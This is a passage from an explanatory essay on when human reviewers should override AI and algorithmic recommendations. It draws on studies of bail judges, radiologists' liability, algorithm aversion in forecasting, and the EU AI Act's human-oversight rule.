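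A better test uses the mistakes a real AI makes, at the rate it normally makes them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time. Half worked with an AI that gave a recommendation and cited the documents behind it. Averaged over the seven requirements, the AI was wrong about 7.3% of the time and the students who used it about 6.3%. These students were more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though by no more than three percentage points. They followed some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students got right, but following correct ones improved their accuracy by more than this reduced it.

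The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, so they must have missed fewer than 3.7 per 100 decisions. They made 6.3 errors per 100 decisions in total, so at least 2.6 were in cases where the AI had been right. Some of these may be questions that a student ran out of time to answer, which the software marked as "satisfied". If none were, at least two in five of the students' errors were wrongful overrides, even though the students did slightly better than the AI.

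## Whether changing the conditions of review reduces wrongful overrides

A ban on overrides would have prevented all of the law students' wrongful overrides, but it would also have made the students less accurate. So a change in working conditions should reduce total errors, not just wrongful overrides. It can do this by helping reviewers choose better which outputs to override, or by getting them to override less if they were overriding far too many. Most of the changes researchers have tried affect how often people override, but few of the studies check whether the remaining overrides are better chosen.

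### Recommendations that take some of the blame

A judge's mistakes in bail cases are visible only when she releases someone. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders are in the same position, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. People in such jobs may override an algorithm's lenient output to protect themselves, even when they agree with its prediction.

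Albright studied a change in Kentucky that let judges share the blame for their bail decisions. Judges could already learn whether a points system rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while the points system stayed the same. Judges could still demand money if they gave a reason, but a few words were enough. They could write "flight risk", for example, which adds little because the score already estimates whether the defendant will turn up in court.

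The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Judges were therefore still overriding the recommendation in about half of cases. Some of the rise may have come from new information, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, and Albright estimates that they had previously done so in only about 80% of cases. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just above and just below the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law, and adjusted for judges who had only just started using the risk levels. The recommendation alone raised the share of lenient decisions in these marginal cases by an estimated 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from 16%, a relative increase of 30–40%.

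In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone.

Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets bail. If the blame for misconduct is 4 and the harm of detention is 1, the expected blame is 0.6 and the expected harm is 0.5, so the judge sets bail. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation and the blame falls to 3, the expected blame drops to 0.45 and the judge releases the defendant without bail, even though the judge still puts the risk of misconduct at 15%.

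The best evidence for this explanation comes from people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low risk, but the share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

On this account, judges become less willing to override recommendations but no better at spotting which ones are wrong. That probably reduced errors for the most obviously harmless defendants, whose recommendations were rarely wrong. But Albright measured bail decisions rather than what defendants did next, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. The cut-off was also a political choice. The legislature recommended leniency for scores below 14, whereas matching what judges were already doing would have meant recommending it only for scores below 4.

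The remaining overrides may not have been well chosen. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites Albright's finding that Kentucky judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### How jurors treat doctors who overrule an AI

People can also be blamed more for a mistake when they have rejected an AI recommendation. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 laypeople act as jurors in two imaginary malpractice cases, including one in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Most of the results for that case come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), and the exact figure in the last row comes from Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

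| What jurors heard about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI in the case) | Just over 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and jurors learned how often its "clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had also missed it. Jurors were more lenient toward radiologists who had disagreed with the AI if they knew the AI's error rate.

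Jurors are right to care about the AI's error rate. Suppose an AI flags 60 scans and only ten of them show a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses one of those flags will usually be right, but any patients who sue will be among the ten with a bleed. A jury that sees only one of those ten cases can easily conclude that the AI was more reliable than the radiologist.

Fear of a lawsuit can raise or lower override rates, depending on what the AI reported. Missing a bleed can lead to a lawsuit, while ordering an unnecessary scan rarely does. A radiologist who fears being sued will therefore accept flags she would otherwise dismiss, and override more "clear" results by ordering follow-ups.

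The jurors' verdicts allow a rough estimate of how much the AI adds to this. Suppose that every missed bleed goes to court, and that losing is 50 times as bad for the radiologist as ordering a needless follow-up. It then pays her to order one whenever the chance of a bleed is above

1 / (1 + 50 × chance of losing in court).

Her threshold for ordering a follow-up comes to a 3.4% chance of a bleed without an AI, 2.7% if the AI has flagged the scan, and 3.8% if the AI has cleared it. Compared with having no AI, her threshold is lower after a flag and higher after a clearance, so she has a reason to follow the AI's output either way. But all three thresholds are below 5%, which would be the right threshold if a missed bleed were really 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up. In that case, patients whose chance of a bleed fell between her threshold and 5% would get scans they didn't need.

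Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes the radiologist's position in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that the extra tests then cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everyone bears the cost.

### When the AI's advice is unusual

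Lawyers once worried that doctors would reject good AI advice because the law favors standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy, then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

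| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Whichever dose the doctor chose, all three groups rated the doctor higher when the AI had recommended it. The difference was not statistically significant for German physicians judging the standard dose or for the German public judging the nonstandard one. Since the treatment and the harm were the same, the AI's agreement apparently led people to judge the doctor less harshly.

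Tacconelli and colleagues instead emphasize the difference between standard and unusual advice. When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups thought rejecting its advice was less reasonable than accepting it. When it recommended something unusual, they thought the two choices were about equally reasonable. The legal pressure therefore falls mainly on doctors who reject both the AI and the usual practice. If advice is more likely to be right when it matches established guidelines, this pressure would discourage the overrides most likely to be wrongful, which would be better than discouraging all overrides equally. However, the experiment didn't test whether the advice was right.

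### Changing who gets blamed

Bernstein and colleagues later found that reading a scan before seeing the AI's flag, as well as after, can reduce the blame a radiologist receives for the same mistake. According to Penn State, they gave 282 mock jurors the brain-bleed case again. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she had read it both times.

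A hospital that adopted double reading might therefore make its radiologists less afraid to disagree with the AI. But the radiologist in the story was equally wrong both times, so the experiment can't show whether a second reading catches mistakes. A second reading could even increase wrongful overrides if radiologists become attached to their first answer and feel safer defending it.

Doctors' organizations want to change the law on who is liable for AI errors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that in November the American Medical Association called for laws protecting doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It also wants hospitals and vendors to be responsible when they require doctors to use a product that makes a harmful error. Currently, the doctor may be left with the blame. In an Alabama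 case over a heart-screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its license left final decisions to doctors.

A liability shield for doctors who follow bad AI advice might not protect those who reject good advice, which would make overriding relatively riskier. That could reduce errors if doctors currently override too much, but it could be dangerous if the AI is weak. Protecting doctors who reviewed the case properly, equally whether they accepted or overrode the advice, would avoid favoring either choice. Telling juries the AI's error rate is a more modest step in that direction.

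### Letting people adjust the output

People may also accept an algorithm more readily if they keep some control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentile ranks on a math test. Participants had to decide in advance whether to use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

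| What people could do with the model's 20 forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Change ten of them by any amount | 73% |

People were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In a larger online study, 47% chose it when they couldn't change the forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. Those with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by only 5 on average.

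Being able to adjust the model's forecasts also seemed to make people more tolerant of its errors. In the last study, people made ten forecasts and then learned how far off they had been. Those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged became less satisfied with the process and less confident in it, while those who could adjust them did not, even though their results were, if anything, slightly worse. This suggests that a reviewer who can override an AI may react less strongly to its mistakes than the participants in the 2015 experiments, who had to accept the model completely or not at all.

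The same study shows what adjustments did to accuracy. For a second set of forecasts, people picked their own method.

| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

The people who chose each method may have differed in care or skill, so these gaps may not be due to the method alone. Still, limited adjustments were no clear improvement on the fixed model, since the difference between 17.9 and 18.2 could easily be due to chance. The gain came from getting people to use the model at all. Combining these errors with the choice rates from the first study gives a rough estimate of that gain. If 32% of people use a fixed model and the rest rely on their own forecasts, the average error is about 22.5. If 76% use an adjustable model, it falls to about 19.5. Making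 everyone use the fixed model would lower it to 18.2.

Letting people adjust an algorithm is a good compromise if they would otherwise ignore it, but less attractive if an employer can require them to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the model's forecasts worse, but think this may be worth accepting.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same task but removed the option of working alone. Its 292 participants chose between recommendations from the model and from another person, which they knew were equally accurate. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendations unchanged, and about 73% of the time when they could change them. But the average error rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0, when they could make changes. The adjusted forecasts were not replacing poor unaided ones, so there was no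 such gain to offset the error that the adjustments added.

Participants were also slightly worse than chance at identifying the recommendations that most needed correcting. They adjusted 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the rest. If the large errors count as wrong outputs and the others as right ones, these rates give a d′ of about −0.1. Participants also changed the recommendations with large errors less, by an average of 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

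This failure is less surprising given that the participants saw the same nine facts about each student as the model did and received no feedback. When the model made a large error, it was usually because the student had done much better or worse than those facts suggested, which participants could not have known from what was on the screen. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about reviewers who have information the model lacks.

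For such reviewers, a limit on the size of adjustments could do harm. If a forecast is 80% too high because it doesn't account for a factory closure that the planner knows about, a 10% limit would block most of the correction. Dietvorst and colleagues note that in the supply-chain companies studied by Fildes and colleagues, large adjustments tended to help and small ones did not. In those companies, a rule against small changes would make more sense than a rule against large ones.

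A hospital cannot limit the size of an override when the answer is yes or no. It could limit the number of overrides instead, but that doesn't help people choose which answers to override, and in the 2018 experiments it worked less reliably than limiting their size. When people forecasting airline traffic could change ten of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, 77% chose to use the model, compared with 47% when they could change none. Yet their overall accuracy was no better, partly because some of them made large, bad changes.

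### Showing reviewers more

Explaining how an algorithm works could, in principle, help reviewers tell its correct outputs from its wrong ones. For example, a reviewer who learns that a model does not account for public holidays knows not to trust its forecast for Christmas Day.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) studied 280 people who forecast hourly bike rentals. Some saw charts of how a forecasting model used each fact, such as temperature or time of day. As in earlier research, people were more likely to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts. The charts had a smaller effect on use that was not statistically significant, though people who saw them made slightly smaller errors.

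Sixty-eight of the participants beat the model, and all but one of them had seen its forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people could find and correct the model's mistakes. Some of them probably could, but luck could explain much of the result. Over 20 forecasts, someone who randomly moved each one up or down by a bike or two would beat the model nearly half the time. A better test would be whether the same people beat the model again on a new set of forecasts.

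Professionals may pay little attention to the algorithmic scores they are shown. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, which estimated the chance of admission from past decisions. The researchers built two similarly accurate models and randomly chose which model's score to show. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but showing officers the higher score made almost no difference to whether an applicant got in, even when the two scores were far apart.

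Officers never saw how uncertain the scores were, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they did. It also can't show whether they were right to disregard the differences, because a college has no single correct list of whom to admit. The result might mean that officers sensibly ignored noise, or that they ignored the scores altogether, in which case a better display would have changed little.

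In Kentucky, by contrast, the risk levels stayed the same, and judges changed their decisions because the legislature told them how to act on those levels. Lee and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in which giving judges a risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. A recommendation that offers protection from blame may influence professionals more than extra information does, but it can therefore change their decisions without improving their judgment.

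### Persuading people to trust algorithms

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the interventions reduced it by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, reducing aversion by 0.55 standard deviations. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend future research on approaches such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful or describing the task in more objective terms.

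These approaches could reduce overrides of a bad algorithm as much as overrides of a good one. Hearing that colleagues like an AI doesn't help a radiologist decide whether it is wrong about a particular scan, though it may still help if she has been overriding the AI too often.

The earlier reviewers show how much depends on this. Suppose an intervention raises a reviewer's override threshold by 0.55 standard deviations and leaves d′ at 1.68. (The effects in the meta-analysis are on measures of aversion, so the size of this shift is only an illustration.)

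| Reviewer | AI error rate | Errors per 1,000 before | Errors per 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 5% | 200 | 97 |
| Reluctant | 30% | 207 | 250 |

The suspicious reviewer makes 112 fewer wrongful overrides and catches nine fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is a large net improvement. The reluctant reviewer, who already accepted too much from a poor AI, now accepts even more. A study that measures only aversion would record both changes as successes. Before trying to increase trust, a hospital would need to know its AI's error rate and whether its reviewers meet the break-even rule.

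### Giving people and AI separate jobs

Another approach is to arrange the work so that reviewers have fewer AI answers to override. In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued for a clearer division between what AI does and what radiologists do. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. They propose three arrangements that hospitals could mix:

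- The AI starts, for example by gathering the relevant parts of a patient's record, and the radiologist interprets the scan.
- The radiologist starts, and the AI then helps with tasks such as writing the report.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest.

The idea fits the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that few cases are best decided by a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction. If the AI only gathers records or drafts reports, it gives no diagnosis for the radiologist to overrule wrongly. But she also goes without its diagnosis, which is a serious loss if the AI reads scans better than she does.

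Letting the AI clear normal scans alone would avoid some needless recalls but miss some cancers. In the earlier screening example, the AI misses ten of the 40 cancers among 10,000 women. Readers in Taib's experiment found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, so about four of these ten would go undetected only because nobody looked. Now suppose the AI correctly clears 7,000 women, and that readers would have called 3% of them back for more tests. The new arrangement avoids 210 needless recalls. It does less harm overall only if a missed cancer is less than about 50 times as bad as a needless recall. (It would also free the readers' time, which could save lives elsewhere.)

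Separating the jobs can also hide mistakes instead of preventing them. Bettelheim reports that experts worry an AI sorting cases by urgency could misjudge one without the doctor ever knowing. The American Medical Association also worries that an AI could base a plausible recommendation on incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the doctor may have no way to check the inputs. A radiologist who relies on an AI's summary of a patient's record could lose the private information that would have justified an override.

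The cases that both handle would still have the same problems, and would probably be the hardest cases. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programs that measure accuracy and patient outcomes before hospitals adopt any of this widely, and for a body to certify AI systems for clinical use. Rajpurkar said that AI able to handle a senior medical resident's range of tasks would change the whole discussion, but that AI could not yet do this.

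### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, instead addresses the risk that people will rely too much on an AI's output. It also requires that overseers have the power to override the system. Both provisions guard against missed overrides, but neither would stop a reviewer from overriding too often.

Sele and Chugunova, who wrote while the Act was still a draft, concluded that putting a human in the loop by default might not be desirable for every decision. Their participants would probably have disagreed. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average, and more than 30% answered 100. People may value human control for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone to hold responsible or to appeal to.

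The power to override is also worth having, even if reviewers should seldom use it. The call screeners in Allegheny County needed it when a glitch produced wrong scores. But a manager or a court might mistake frequent overrides for proof that oversight is working.

It is less clear what oversight should mean for scans that an AI clears alone. Radiologists could read a random sample of them without seeing the AI's result, and someone could have the power to stop the system if it misses too much. This would give the hospital an up-to-date estimate of the AI's error rate, which reviewers need to know how readily to override it. It wouldn't help most of the patients whose scans the AI misreads, because their scans wouldn't be in the sample.
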